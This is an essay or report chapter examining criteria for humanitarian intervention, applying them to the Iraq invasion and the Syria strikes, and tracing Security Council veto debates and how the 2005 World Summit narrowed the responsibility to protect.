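The invasion of Iraq is an unusually full test of the criteria. The United States and its allies justified it mainly by citing Saddam Hussein's supposed weapons of mass destruction and links to terrorists. When they didn't find the weapons, the Bush administration relied increasingly on the argument that Saddam had been a tyrant. In his essay, Roth asked whether the war could qualify as a humanitarian intervention. Human Rights Watch's test, which drew partly on the Commission's report, required ongoing or imminent mass slaughter and considered five further factors.

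The invasion of Iraq did not meet the threshold. Human Rights Watch estimated that the government had murdered or "disappeared" about a quarter of a million Iraqis over 25 years. Roth accepted that intervention would have been justified in 1988, when the government slaughtered some 100,000 Kurds. But the killing had ebbed by March 2003, and there was no evidence that another mass slaughter was about to begin. Roth thought past atrocities called for prosecution, and that only current or imminent ones could justify an invasion.

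That was enough to settle the question, but Roth went through the other factors as well:

- Last resort: no. Other governments had never tried to prosecute Saddam. Human Rights Watch had spent years looking for a government that would bring a genocide case against Iraq, and none would.
- Humanitarian purpose: no. Concern for Iraqis was at best a subsidiary motive, and this affected how the coalition fought and governed.
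- Respect for the laws of war: largely, but not entirely. The coalition took great care with fixed targets. But all 50 of its strikes on Iraqi leaders missed them, and the US Army used cluster munitions in populated areas.
- More good than harm: probably yes, judging by what was known in March 2003.
- Approval by the Security Council or another multilateral body: no. Human Rights Watch would waive this in an emergency, but there wasn't one.

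The finding on last resort depends heavily on what would have happened if Saddam had been indicted. Roth admitted that an indictment might not have worked, but argued from the examples of Slobodan Milosevic in Yugoslavia and Charles Taylor in Liberia that it could have weakened Saddam's support. A defender of the war could reply that Saddam had survived a military defeat and more than a decade of sanctions and would have ignored an indictment. Under the Commission's wording, that might count as reasonable grounds for skipping prosecution. Roth's argument was stronger mainly because no massacre was under way, so trying an indictment first would have done comparatively little harm.

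Roth's evidence about motive is more mixed. The US Army's chief of staff had predicted that the operation would need several hundred thousand troops, but the Pentagon sent about 150,000, few of them trained in policing. The American administrator then disbanded the Iraqi army and police. Roth argued that a coalition with a dominant humanitarian purpose would have prepared better for the disorder. It might have, but well-meaning governments can also plan badly. Roth himself blamed the poor planning partly on wishful thinking and too much faith in high-tech weapons. The coalition's stated reasons for the war are stronger evidence that its primary purpose was not humanitarian.

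According to the Carnegie Council's *Was the Iraq War a "Humanitarian" Intervention?*, the law professor Fernando Tesón reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that the war had a humanitarian intention, to end tyranny, even if it lacked a humanitarian motive. The distinction between intention and motive is real. A hospital that treats patients for profit still aims to cure them. But the Commission would have rejected Tesón's conclusion, since it did not accept overthrowing a regime as an aim in itself, nor did it accept tyranny without mass killing as a just cause.

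Britain's official inquiry judged the war's prospects more harshly than Roth did. In *Statement by Sir John Chilcot*, its chairman, Chilcot (2016), reported that the invasion and the instability after it had killed at least 150,000 Iraqis by July 2009, most of them civilians, and displaced more than a million people. Tony Blair, then prime minister, had told the inquiry that nobody could have known the difficulties in advance. Chilcot disagreed, because officials had explicitly identified the risks of internal strife, Iranian interference, regional instability and al-Qaeda activity before the war. Roth's one favourable finding therefore looks generous, though he wrote less than a year after the invasion, with far less evidence.

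### Blair's five questions

In *The Blair Doctrine*, a speech given in Chicago in April 1999 during the Kosovo war, Blair (1999) proposed five considerations of his own for deciding when to intervene in other people's conflicts. He also said that no state should feel it has the right to change another's political system. Freedman had written the first draft of the passage in a few days at the request of Blair's chief of staff.

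The five questions predate the Commission's tests by two years and overlap with them, but they are meant to guide a government's own decisions and do not cover who may authorize force. The table lists them alongside the evidence from Iraq, as Freedman and Chilcot described it.

| Blair's question | Nearest equivalent in the Commission's report | Iraq in March 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| Are we sure of our case? | Just cause, and the evidence for it | The government was sure, but the intelligence was flawed |
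| Have we exhausted diplomacy? | Last resort | No: inspections and containment could have continued |
| Are there sensible military options? | Reasonable prospects | Yes, for the invasion itself: Baghdad fell in less than a month |
| Are we prepared for the long term? | The separate responsibility to rebuild | No: planning was wholly inadequate |
| Are national interests involved? | None; right intention only tolerates self-interest | Blair probably gave priority to the alliance with the United States |

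Freedman called these questions "tests" in his draft. Blair called them considerations and said they were not "absolute tests". The change matters because a government weighing considerations can let a strong answer to one question outweigh a bad answer to another. Freedman thought Blair might have let the American alliance outweigh everything else. The Commission's conditions, by contrast, are cumulative, so a war that fails one of them is unjustified.

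Blair also changed the first question. Freedman had wanted governments to make sure of the evidence of humanitarian distress and not rush in on the basis of media reports. In his speech, Blair dropped that warning and added that force is sometimes the only way to deal with dictators.

Freedman found no evidence that Blair's government had applied the questions systematically before the Iraq war. Blair later wrote that they showed "what a finely balanced case it was". Colin Powell also published questions about the use of force, in 1992, when he was chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff. He used a march on Baghdad as an example of a war they would discourage. Eleven years later, as secretary of state, he made the public case for invading Iraq.

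Freedman concluded that criteria are best treated as questions for governments to confront whenever they consider force, because a government is unlikely to be confident that it has met them all. This view is realistic about how governments behave, but it gives up much of the restraint that the Commission wanted. Britain did worst on the questions about diplomacy and the long term, and its leaders could have answered both before the war.

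### Syria: similar tests without Council approval

The British government later turned criteria of this kind into a legal argument. On 21 August 2013 a chemical attack killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Eight days later the UK government's *Chemical weapon use by Syrian regime* (2013) asserted that, if the Security Council was blocked, Britain could still lawfully use force under a doctrine of humanitarian intervention. It set three conditions:

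- There is convincing evidence, "generally accepted by the international community as a whole", of extreme and large-scale humanitarian distress that requires urgent relief.
- It is objectively clear that there is no practicable alternative to force if lives are to be saved.
- The force is necessary and proportionate to the aim of relieving the suffering, and strictly limited to that aim in time and scope.

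These conditions correspond roughly to just cause, last resort and a combination of proportional means and right intention. They include no separate test of right authority or of whether the action is likely to do more good than harm.

Parliament rejected military action that evening. Before the end of the year Syria had promised to give up its chemical weapons, so there was a diplomatic alternative. It is hard to draw a firm conclusion from this, because the threat of force may have helped to produce the promise, and the British government later complained that Syria had not kept it.

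After another chemical attack killed up to 75 people in Douma on 7 April 2018, Britain, France and the United States bombed Syrian targets. The UK government's *Syria action* (2018) relied on the same three conditions. It argued that there was no practicable alternative because Russia had vetoed action in the Council, and diplomacy, sanctions and a 2017 American strike on a Syrian airbase had not stopped the attacks. But the failure of the 2017 strike gave reason to doubt that another limited strike would work. The Commission's reasonable prospects test would have required the government to address that doubt.

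The strikes were also a poor match for the suffering used to justify them. To satisfy the first condition, distress on a large scale, the UK government cited more than 400,000 deaths in the whole war. The three chemical attacks for which it gave death tolls had killed roughly 950 people. The government stressed that the strikes were "not about regime change or intervening in a civil war", which helped it to satisfy the third condition but also meant that the strikes could do very little about most of the suffering it had cited.

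Akande (2018), an Oxford law professor, rejected the British position in *The Legality of the UK's Air Strikes on the Assad Government*, an opinion for the deputy leader of the opposition Labour Party. Akande's main objection was that the strikes fell outside the UN Charter's two exceptions to the ban on force and lacked Syria's consent. Britain therefore needed to show that customary law had created another exception, for humanitarian intervention. A custom requires general practice that states accept as law, and only a handful of governments, including Belgium and Denmark, had endorsed this exception. The United States and France had not invoked it even for strikes they took part in. In 2000 the Group of 77, which represents about 130 developing countries, had explicitly rejected any right of humanitarian intervention.

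Akande's view is that even a genuine custom would not have been enough, because it could not override the Charter or the ban on force, which is a peremptory norm of international law. States can reinterpret a treaty, but only if all its parties agree. Britain could not rely on R2P either, because the 2005 Summit text reserves forceful action to the Security Council.

These objections are strong on existing law, but they don't show that the three conditions would be bad rules if states adopted them. Akande's other criticisms apply to the conditions themselves. The BBC's *Can the UK legally attack Syria?* had described the evidential bar as "both high and wide", because the evidence must persuade the international community as a whole. But in 2018 Britain and its allies struck before international chemical weapons inspectors had reached Douma, and the British government decided for itself that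 it had met the condition. Akande warned that if every state could do the same, any of them could go to war whenever it judged that force was right.

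## Right authority: who may decide

Akande's warning about the strikes on Syria was about who decides. The sixth test of the International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty, right authority, is meant to take the final decision away from the governments that want to intervene. In chapter 6 of its report, the Commission gave that decision to the UN Security Council. The Commission then had to consider what should happen if the Council fails to act.

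### The Commission's sequence

The Commission was "in absolutely no doubt" that no other body was better suited to the task. It knew the complaints about the Council: no African or Latin American country has a permanent seat, the Council does not answer to the General Assembly, and no court can review its decisions. But states almost always accept that the Council's authorization makes an operation lawful, and no other body has that standing. The Commission therefore wanted to make the Council work better, not to replace it. It proposed the following steps:

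1. Governments that want to intervene ask the Council for authorization before they act, in every case. The Council can also raise the matter itself, or the Secretary-General can do so under Article 99.
2. The Council deals promptly with any request that involves allegations of large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, and seeks adequate verification of the facts.
3. Permanent members do not veto a resolution that otherwise has majority support, unless their vital interests are involved.
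4. If the Council rejects the proposal or does not deal with it in a reasonable time, its supporters can take it to the General Assembly under the "Uniting for Peace" procedure.
5. Alternatively, a regional organization can act within its own area and seek the Council's approval afterwards.

"Uniting for Peace" is a 1950 General Assembly resolution for crises in which disagreement among the permanent members keeps the Council from acting. It lets the Assembly meet in emergency special session within 24 hours. Nobody has a veto there, but a proposal needs a two-thirds majority. The Commission thought that an overwhelming vote would give an intervention great legitimacy, and that even the possibility of one would put pressure on the Council. It doubted that two-thirds of all governments would often support a war that the Council had not backed, though it thought Kosovo and Rwanda might conceivably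 have been exceptions.

Even a two-thirds vote has limited legal effect. *General Assembly Engagement on Peace and Security in the 80th Session* (Gaston, 2026) explains that the 1950 resolution gave the Assembly no new powers and that the Assembly's recommendations are not binding. The Assembly can set up a peacekeeping force, but the force needs the consent of the state where it deploys, which a government massacring its own people is unlikely to give. The International Court of Justice advised in 1962 that the Assembly should refer coercive action back to the Council.

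The war in Ukraine shows how much the procedure can achieve. After Russia vetoed a draft Council resolution on its invasion in February 2022, the Assembly met in emergency session, deplored the aggression and called on Russia to withdraw. Later that year it suspended Russia from the Human Rights Council and recommended an international register of the damage. In February 2026 it was still calling for a ceasefire.

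Regional organizations have some practical advantages. Neighbouring states usually understand a conflict better than distant ones, and they have to deal with the refugees. But they are often reluctant to intervene, because a government that approves action against a neighbour may be the next target. The UN Charter also requires regional organizations to get the Council's authorization before they act. The Commission saw "certain leeway" in this requirement, because the Council had approved West African interventions in Liberia and Sierra Leone after they had begun.

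These are poor precedents. In *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention* (2011), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane judged both operations ineffective and noted that some of the West African units had used them as an opportunity to pillage. Later approval is useful when the Council is slow, but much less useful when a permanent member is determined to stop the operation, because that member can also veto the approval.

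### A warning or a licence?

The Commission ended the sequence by warning the Council that if it stands by during the most extreme atrocities, other governments "may not rule out other means" of stopping them. The Commission saw two dangers in this. States acting without the UN's discipline might intervene for the wrong reasons or neglect the precautionary tests. Or they might meet every criterion and succeed, and the public could then conclude that the world didn't need the UN, which would do lasting damage to the UN's credibility.

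Read literally, this is a prediction and gives nobody permission to act. The Commission thought it would be impossible to find consensus on any proposal that recognized an intervention as valid without authorization from the Council or the Assembly. It also said it would be "quite premature" to claim that customary law already contained a rule based on the responsibility to protect. But it never said that states must stand aside. It asked whether international order suffers more when states bypass the Council or when the Council stands by while people are slaughtered, and left the question open. Its members had disagreed about how much room to leave for action outside the Council, so the report probably had to be ambiguous to be unanimous.

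This leaves a gap in the sixth test, because the Commission named the best authority but did not say what is lawful when a veto blocks it. Under the Charter, states may then use force only in self-defence. The Commission neither endorsed that rule for the worst cases nor proposed another. A government that believes it has met the other five tests can therefore read the warning as encouragement, while a government that fears intervention can point out that the Commission approved nothing outside the UN. The Commission also did not define a "reasonable time", so an impatient government can decide for itself when the Council has failed.

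### Attempts to restrain the veto

The gap would matter much less if the permanent members used the veto sparingly. The Commission proposed a code of conduct for its use, an idea that a senior representative of one of the five had raised informally. The code's exception for vital interests was large because each permanent member would judge its own interests. The Commission also argued that a state that insists on keeping its own veto has a weaker case for ignoring the Council when another member vetoes, which applies directly to Kosovo and Syria.

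Reformers have relied on voluntary restraint because they have almost no chance of changing the Charter. According to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026), an amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of the Assembly and ratification by two-thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members. The great powers insisted on the veto at the founding conference in 1945. Tom Connally, an American senator, told delegates who opposed it that they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto but had also torn up the Charter, and he then tore up his copy of the draft.

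The permanent members resisted even mild proposals. In 2012 a group of small states drafted a General Assembly resolution suggesting that the five explain their vetoes and not use them in cases of mass atrocity. The group withdrew the draft after the permanent members pressured its supporters, according to UNA-UK's *UN Security Council and the responsibility to protect*. Two voluntary pledges followed.

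France proposed in 2013 that the permanent members collectively limit their use of the veto in cases of mass atrocity. In August 2015, with Mexico's support, it launched a political declaration to that effect. By July 2022, 104 member states and two UN observers had signed it, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *List of Supporters of the Political Declaration on Suspension of Veto* (2022).

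The other pledge is a code of conduct from the Accountability, Coherence and Transparency (ACT) Group, which consists mostly of small and medium-sized states. States that join promise not to vote against a "credible draft resolution" for timely and decisive action to prevent or end genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes. The code had 29 supporters when the group published the final text in its *Explanatory Note on the Code of Conduct* (2015). Its *List of Supporters of the Code of Conduct regarding Security Council action* (2024) shows 130 by January 2024.

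Unlike the French declaration, the code also applies to the Council's elected members, and its central pledge contains no exception for vital interests. But a state can still oppose a draft by saying it isn't credible. The wording also constrains permanent members more effectively than elected ones, who can deny a draft the nine votes it needs by abstaining.

The bigger problem is that the permanent members that use the veto, China, Russia and the United States, were not among the early supporters. A few weeks after the code's launch, the Coalition for the ICC's *Curbing Security Council vetoes* listed France and the United Kingdom as the only permanent members behind it, and France as the only one behind the declaration. Neither country has cast a veto since about the end of the Cold War, so they gave up little. In July 2026 Liechtenstein's representative, Nardi (2026), in *The Responsibility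 to Protect and the Prevention of Genocide, War Crimes*, was still urging current and incoming Council members to sign the code, and complained that the veto or the threat of it too often blocked action.

The pledges do not appear to have reduced the use of the veto. Security Council Report counted 36 vetoes on 30 drafts from 1990 to 2014, and 47 vetoes on 37 drafts in the ten years from 2015, when both pledges began. Without the pledges the total might have been higher, because relations among the great powers worsened over the same period and the war in Syria alone accounted for 14 of the 37 drafts. But the pledges seem unlikely to have restrained governments that had not made them.

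### Making the Assembly debate every veto

In April 2022 the General Assembly tried to increase the political pressure on states that use the veto. It adopted, without a vote, a rule championed by Liechtenstein that requires the Assembly to debate the situation within ten working days of any veto, unless it is already meeting in emergency special session on the same matter. The United States backed the rule, and its ambassador called it a significant step toward accountability, as the Taipei Times (2022) reported.

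Gaston's record of vetoes since then has 20 entries up to September 2026. The Assembly debated 14 of these cases under the new rule and took up the other six in emergency sessions. Russia cast a veto in 12 cases, four of them together with China, and the United States did so in eight. Some of the vetoes did not concern atrocities, such as those on North Korean weapons and on an application for UN membership.

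So governments are following the procedure, but it is much less clear that it changes how the permanent members vote. Christian Wenaweser, the Liechtenstein ambassador who led the effort, said it had "been more successful than I hoped and thought", according to PassBlue's *The UN Veto Initiative 'Hits a Nerve'* (2024). In the same year the permanent members vetoed seven drafts, the most since 1986. Gaston's record has three entries for 2025 and one for 2026, up to September. The drop might be a sign of restraint, but governments may also be holding back drafts they expect to be vetoed, which a count of vetoes would miss.

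The debates have also led to little action. In September 2025 the United States vetoed a draft resolution demanding a ceasefire in Gaza, and in April 2026 China and Russia vetoed one on attacks on shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. Many governments criticized both vetoes in the Assembly, but neither debate led to an Assembly resolution. Gaston pointed out that the Assembly could have adopted one, since it has often called for ceasefires and asked the Secretary-General to mediate.

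Some governments now want legal limits on the veto. Liechtenstein (2026) insists that Article 27(3) of the Charter, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain, is a binding obligation. A group of states circulated a draft resolution on this but did not table it in the session that ended in September 2026. The resolution would do little for right authority, because the duty to abstain does not apply to votes on force. Slovenia has proposed asking the International Court of Justice whether the law limits vetoes in cases of widespread atrocities. That would address the problem more directly, but a permanent member could ignore the court's advisory opinion, which would not be binding.

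### The case for insisting on approval

Given this record, a government facing a massacre might reasonably ask why it should wait for the Council. The political scientist Stefano Recchia answered this in Recchia (2016), in *Authorising humanitarian intervention*, accepting that the Council is unrepresentative and its procedures hard to defend on democratic grounds. Recchia judged the procedures by their results, and argued that requiring multilateral approval has five benefits:

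- It makes war between major powers less likely. A government tends to assume that others share its benign view of its own motives, but its rivals may see a rescue mission as an act of aggression.
- It helps to expose pretexts, because a state that seeks approval has to show its evidence to others and explain its plans.
- It reduces honest mistakes. Officials under pressure to "do something" can settle on a conclusion early and then ignore evidence against it. Foreign governments are less likely to share their bias.
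- It gives rebels less reason to provoke atrocities in the hope of foreign rescue.
- It makes other countries more willing to help afterwards. After the invasion of Iraq, countries other than the United States and Britain initially supplied about 16,000 troops, but only about 7,000 remained by May 2007.

Recchia accepts approval from a standing regional organization as second best to approval from the Security Council, if the organization has a security mandate and its strongest member can't simply dictate its decisions. NATO and the African Union qualify. The Organization of American States did not in 1965, when Washington dominated it too much for it to restrain the American intervention in the Dominican Republic. Because "some coalition is always available," as one former American official put it, Recchia excludes coalitions that a government assembles for the occasion.

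The evidence on honest mistakes comes mainly from the Balkans. Madeleine Albright, then US ambassador to the UN, suggested in a secret April 1993 memo that the United States might have to use air power against the Bosnian Serbs unilaterally. President Clinton waited for NATO's agreement, and Recchia argued that waiting raised the standard of evidence and committed the allies to supplying peacekeepers. But the delay lasted more than two years, and the Srebrenica massacre happened during it. Nobody can know whether earlier bombing would have prevented the massacre, but a fair assessment of waiting has to include that possible harm as well as the benefits.

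Libya poses a different problem for Recchia's argument, as he acknowledged. In 2011 the Council authorized force quickly, based on what might happen to civilians in Benghazi, and American defence officials later called the decision "intelligence light". When most governments already favour intervention, the need for approval does little to test the evidence. The intervening states then pursued regime change, which Russia considered a breach of the mandate, so approval did not prevent tension between major powers either.

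The usual counterexamples are Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia in 1978, which overthrew the Khmer Rouge, and Tanzania's invasion of Uganda in 1979, which removed Idi Amin. Both stopped large-scale atrocities without multilateral approval. Recchia replied that the invaders were protecting their own security and that neither Cambodia nor Uganda found lasting peace. Motives matter little in an argument that judges procedures by their results. The lack of lasting peace is a stronger objection, since Uganda's next civil war may have killed 500,000 people, more than had died under Amin. But the relevant comparison is with what would have happened if Amin and the Khmer Rouge had stayed in power.

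Recchia also argued that critics blame the veto for failures that have other causes. In April and May 1994 no state asked the Council for a mandate to stop the genocide in Rwanda, though the Council would probably have granted one. Russia and China did use their vetoes over Syria, but he thought that even there the Western powers had little desire for a major intervention. He conceded that an unbiased, well-informed and capable state might in theory be right to act alone, but thought such a case so unlikely that in practice unauthorized intervention should be impermissible.

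### Legitimate, but not exclusively

Buchanan and Keohane also judge the Council partly by its results, but reach a different conclusion. They separate legitimacy from legality. An institution is legitimate, in their sense, if it has the right to rule: others have a reason to comply with its decisions because it made them, even if they disagree with the content. It doesn't have to be fully just. They proposed a set of criteria, which they call the Complex Standard, and assessed the Council against it:

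- Minimal moral acceptability: the Council generally passes, because forces under UN command do not show a systematic pattern of serious abuses.
- Institutional integrity, meaning that its practice roughly matches its stated goals: the record is mixed. The Council is not consistently corrupt, but it failed to take serious steps to stop mass killing in Bosnia, Rwanda, Darfur and Congo.
- Comparative benefit, meaning that the world is better off with it than without it: it probably passes, mainly because careful studies have found that peacekeeping works.
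- Transparency: it does badly, because the most important negotiations are secret, although secrecy may help the great powers to agree.
- Accountability: it does badly here too. No court reviews its decisions, and permanent members rarely pay a serious price for a veto.
- Capacity to revise its goals: it does better, because it now gives more weight to human rights, but the veto remains entrenched.

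An institution can be legitimate without meeting every criterion, and Buchanan and Keohane concluded that the Council is legitimate, though highly flawed. But they argued that it isn't exclusively legitimate, so others may sometimes decide on intervention without its approval. The Council has repeatedly failed to authorize justified interventions, and the veto makes improvement unlikely. If an institution keeps failing at one of its main purposes, obstructs others who would do the job and is unlikely to reform, others may try to build something better, as long as it has a reasonable chance of working and the risks are acceptable. Buchanan and Keohane believed at least one such alternative was available.

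Buchanan and Keohane considered a coalition of democracies that could authorize force when the UN Security Council would not, but doubted that it was worth the risk. China and Russia would probably see it as a hostile alliance, and their reaction could disrupt cooperation on trade and climate change. Buchanan and Keohane preferred precommitment regimes, in which a state consents in advance to intervention by states it has chosen.

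The two arguments conflict most clearly over Rwanda. Buchanan and Keohane rightly count it among the Council's worst failures, but a second authority would not have helped in April and May 1994, when no government was seeking permission to intervene. They admit that a new institution would not necessarily make states more willing to act. Their case for a second authority is stronger when willing states face a veto, as over Kosovo. But Recchia accepts NATO's approval of that war as a substitute for the Council's, while acknowledging that under international law only the Council can authorize humanitarian intervention.

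The practical disagreement is therefore smaller than it first appears. Recchia would let some existing regional bodies approve an intervention, and Buchanan and Keohane would let states create new ones under strict conditions. Neither argument supports the 2018 strikes on Syria, which Britain, France and the United States carried out after agreeing among themselves that their evidence was good enough.

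## How the 2005 World Summit narrowed the doctrine

The International Commission on Intervention and State Sovereignty could not bind governments, so its six tests were only proposals. Three UN documents revised them between December 2004 and September 2005. The first two contained similar conditions, but the third, which governments adopted at the World Summit, left most of them out.

The criteria had poor prospects from the start. Bellamy (2008), in *The Responsibility to Protect and the Problem of Military Intervention*, recounted that when Security Council members discussed the Commission's report at a retreat in May 2002, the United States rejected criteria because it did not want to limit its use of the veto. Russia and China feared that others would use criteria to bypass the Council, and Britain and France doubted that criteria would make governments more willing to act. In 2003,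 after the invasion of Iraq, a group of centre-left governments turned down a British proposal to endorse criteria because they feared that someone would use them to justify the war. The war failed most of the Commission's tests, so these governments evidently did not trust others to apply them honestly.

### The High-level Panel's five criteria

In 2003 Kofi Annan appointed the High-level Panel on Threats, Challenges and Change, a group of 16 mostly retired politicians and officials, to recommend reforms to the UN. Gareth Evans, a member, wrote in *The Birth of R2P* (2026) that he made it his priority to get the Panel to support R2P. It did so in its December 2004 report, *A More Secure World*, which also proposed five criteria for the Security Council to consider whenever it decides whether to authorize force. The first, seriousness of threat, is whether the harm is clear and serious enough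 to justify force. The other four (proper purpose, last resort, proportional means and balance of consequences) are the Commission's precautionary tests with slightly different names.

The Panel mainly changed the scope of the criteria. The Commission had written its tests for mass atrocities, whereas the Panel's criteria would apply to any use of force, including force against terrorists or a state acquiring dangerous weapons. For threats inside a country, the Panel added serious violations of the laws of war to the list of harms but required any anticipated harm to be imminent.

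The Panel also removed the options for bypassing the Security Council that the Commission had left open. In *Constructing the Responsibility to Protect*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews with many of the diplomats involved, Pollentine (2012) argued that the Panel had to do this to reach agreement. Two members, the former Russian prime minister Yevgeny Primakov and the former Chinese foreign minister Qian Qichen, were sceptical of intervention. Evans remembered anxious Chinese officials touching Qian's sleeve during the discussions. Qian said nothing when the Panel tested for consensus, and the others took his silence as assent. Evans still isn't certain whether Qian had made a decision or wasn't paying attention.

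The Panel asked the five permanent members to pledge not to use the veto in cases of genocide and large-scale human rights abuses. It also suggested "indicative voting", in which Council members would publicly declare their positions on a proposed action. The Panel's members did not expect much from the criteria. The British diplomat David Hannay, who helped Evans edit the report, told Pollentine that the criteria were a "long shot".

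### Annan separates protection from force

Annan published his own proposals, *In Larger Freedom*, in March 2005. He asked the Security Council to adopt a resolution setting out principles much like the Panel's five criteria, and to apply them when it considered using force. He left out the veto pledge and indicative voting.

Annan also left the criteria in the chapter on security but moved R2P to a section on the rule of law in a chapter on human dignity. Bellamy thought Annan wanted to show that R2P was about more than force and to protect it from the "almost inevitable" rejection of the criteria. Pollentine found that there was also a more mundane reason. Annan's staff had organized the report around development, security and human rights, and moving R2P helped to balance the three parts. Separating the two made it easy for governments to accept R2P and reject the criteria.

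Some governments wanted criteria. The African Union endorsed the Panel's version in March 2005, and several African states thought criteria would make the Council more transparent and accountable. But South Africa insisted on adding that the guidelines should not undermine the international responsibility to protect. Russia said it could support criteria if nobody treated them as limiting the Council or as pushing it to use force. Pollentine pointed out that criteria with those conditions would have changed nothing. China doubted that one set of criteria could fit crises with such different causes.

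### Who opposed what

Edward Luck, who later became the UN's special adviser on R2P, argued in *Sovereignty, Choice, and the Responsibility to Protect* that developing countries' worries about sovereignty were more about territory, while developed countries' were more about keeping control of their own decisions. In 2005 developing countries feared becoming targets of intervention, and the United States feared that the text would limit its freedom to decide when to intervene and when not to.

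Negotiators worked through a series of drafts from June. The August draft still gave states an "obligation" to use peaceful means against atrocities and a "shared responsibility" to take collective action, and it asked the permanent members to refrain from vetoes over genocide, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. The criteria were already unlikely to survive. According to Bellamy, negotiators reduced them to a promise of further discussion to keep the support of the United States, China, Russia and India. The diplomats promoting R2P recognized that criteria would be a "bridge too far" for Washington and never seriously pressed for them.

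John Bolton became US ambassador to the UN on 1 August. On 17 August the United States circulated about 700 amendments to the whole summit document, and on 30 August Bolton (2005) sent other delegations a letter explaining the American position on R2P. He accepted that each state must protect its own population and rejected the argument that the principle of non-intervention prevents the Security Council from acting. But he denied that the UN, the Council or any state had a legal obligation to intervene. He also argued that the measures to take in a particular case "cannot be pre-determined in the abstract", which is a direct objection to the Commission's project of agreeing on rules before a crisis.

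Bolton's line edits followed from these views. He changed the "obligation" to use peaceful means into a "moral responsibility". He also replaced the draft's recognition of a shared responsibility to take collective action with a statement that states "stand ready" to take it. He wanted to delete a reference to preventing incitement because the American constitution protects free speech. He also wanted to leave open the possibility of action without the Council's authorization. *Bolton Voices Opposition to U.N. Proposals* (Lynch, 2005) reported that the Bush administration feared limits on its authority to use force and new legal duties to intervene.

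Russia, China, India and many developing countries opposed criteria for nearly the opposite reason. They thought a government could declare the criteria met and then go to war without Security Council approval. In April 2005, India's ambassador, Nirupam Sen, warned against using the discussion to legitimize a right of humanitarian intervention or "some kind of 'military humanism'". India also proposed that the Council's permanent members promise not to veto R2P measures. The permanent members refused (Bellamy 2006, *Whither the Responsibility to Protect*, notes), and the final text left out any restraint on the veto.

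Evans blamed Bolton for playing a "wrecking-ball role" at the Summit. Bellamy argued in a later book that the American amendments destroyed an existing consensus, including one on R2P. Pollentine's account is more convincing because it relies on what officials said at the time. On 5 August the negotiators in charge of the draft called it a work in progress. On 22 August British diplomats in New York reported to London that the "real negotiations" were only just starting. Many governments would have rejected the "obligation" and the veto clause anyway, so Bolton probably sped up the narrowing of the text more than he caused it.

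R2P itself nearly failed. Evans recalled that Russia and a small group of developing countries fought it almost to the end. He mostly credited its survival to sub-Saharan African governments, led by South Africa, which told other developing countries that indifference to atrocities was a greater sin than intervention. The Canadian prime minister, Paul Martin, also lobbied leaders of wavering countries, notably India. On 13 September, the day before the Summit opened, states still disputed many passages in the wider document. UN officials removed whatever states could not agree on and asked ambassadors to accept or reject the rest as a whole.

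### The four versions compared

The table sets out what happened to each part of the proposal.

| | Commission, December 2001 | High-level Panel, December 2004 | *In Larger Freedom*, March 2005 | Summit text, September 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms covered | Large-scale loss of life or ethnic cleansing, actual or apprehended | Genocide and other large-scale killing, ethnic cleansing, serious violations of humanitarian law | Genocide, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity | Genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing, crimes against humanity |
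| Trigger | State is unwilling or unable to protect its people, or is the perpetrator | State is "powerless or unwilling" to prevent the harm | State is unable or unwilling | Peaceful means are inadequate and authorities are "manifestly failing" |
| Precautionary tests | Four | Four, for any use of force | Similar principles, for the Council to adopt in a resolution | None, except that peaceful means must be inadequate |
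| Authority | Security Council first, then the General Assembly or regional organizations | Security Council | Security Council | Security Council |
| Veto restraint | No veto of a majority-backed resolution unless vital interests are involved | No veto in cases of genocide or large-scale abuses | None | None |
| Duty of other states | Responsibility passes to them | A "collective international responsibility" | Responsibility shifts to them | A responsibility to use peaceful means; for collective action, only "prepared" to act, "case-by-case" |

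The list of harms became clearer, because international courts and treaties have defined genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in some detail. Ethnic cleansing is the exception. Sulyok noted in *Understanding the Responsibility to Protect* that it is not a separate crime in international law and is very hard to define. But the Summit text is looser than the Commission's threshold in one respect, because it does not require the harm to be large-scale. Bolton wanted to add "other large-scale atrocities", partly to make clear that minor war crimes did not count, but the other governments did not adopt his wording.

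The new trigger is harder to meet, especially for early action. "Unwilling or unable" describes a government's intentions and capacity, whereas "manifestly failing" describes a result that outsiders can see. A government may clearly be unable to stop a massacre that its enemies are preparing, but it is not yet manifestly failing to protect anyone. One advantage of the new wording is that outsiders do not have to prove what the government intends. The change does not seem to have come from Washington, since Bolton's version still had "unwilling or unable".

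The Summit text also applies the same trigger to every kind of collective action, which, as Sulyok explained, includes freezing assets, travel bans and arms embargoes as well as military force. The Commission had set a higher bar for force than for these milder measures. The Summit text also reduces the last-resort test to a requirement that peaceful means be inadequate, and it omits intention, proportionality and the prospects of success.

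Bolton got most of what he wanted on whether states have a duty to act. The final text says states "are prepared to take collective action", close to his "stand ready". It does give them a responsibility to use peaceful means, and it leaves out the qualifier "moral" that he wanted. The phrase "on a case-by-case basis" means that the Council need not act even when the trigger is met, and Bellamy called it a deliberate attempt to weaken the Council's responsibility. Russia, China and India also got what they most wanted, because the text mentions collective action only "through the Security Council" and in accordance with the UN Charter.

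### An advance, or nothing new?

Supporters saw the Summit text as a historic step even without the tests. In *The United Nations and the Responsibility to Protect*, Luck (2008) argued that it had unusual political weight because the largest gathering of national leaders in history had adopted it unanimously, including leaders of states that had never joined the relevant human rights treaties. He added that it forced governments to take a position on sovereignty after years of vague debate, and that R2P survived when the whole section on disarmament and nuclear proliferation did not. The Security Council reaffirmed the principle in April 2006, after six months of persuasion.

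The sceptical view is that the text gave the Council no new power. The Council had been treating internal crises as threats to international peace since the early 1990s, and Bolton wrote that it was already "fully empowered" to act. The United Nations' *About the Responsibility to Protect* calls the two paragraphs a "political commitment" that rests on existing law. Luck accepted that the part on international response created no new legal obligations.

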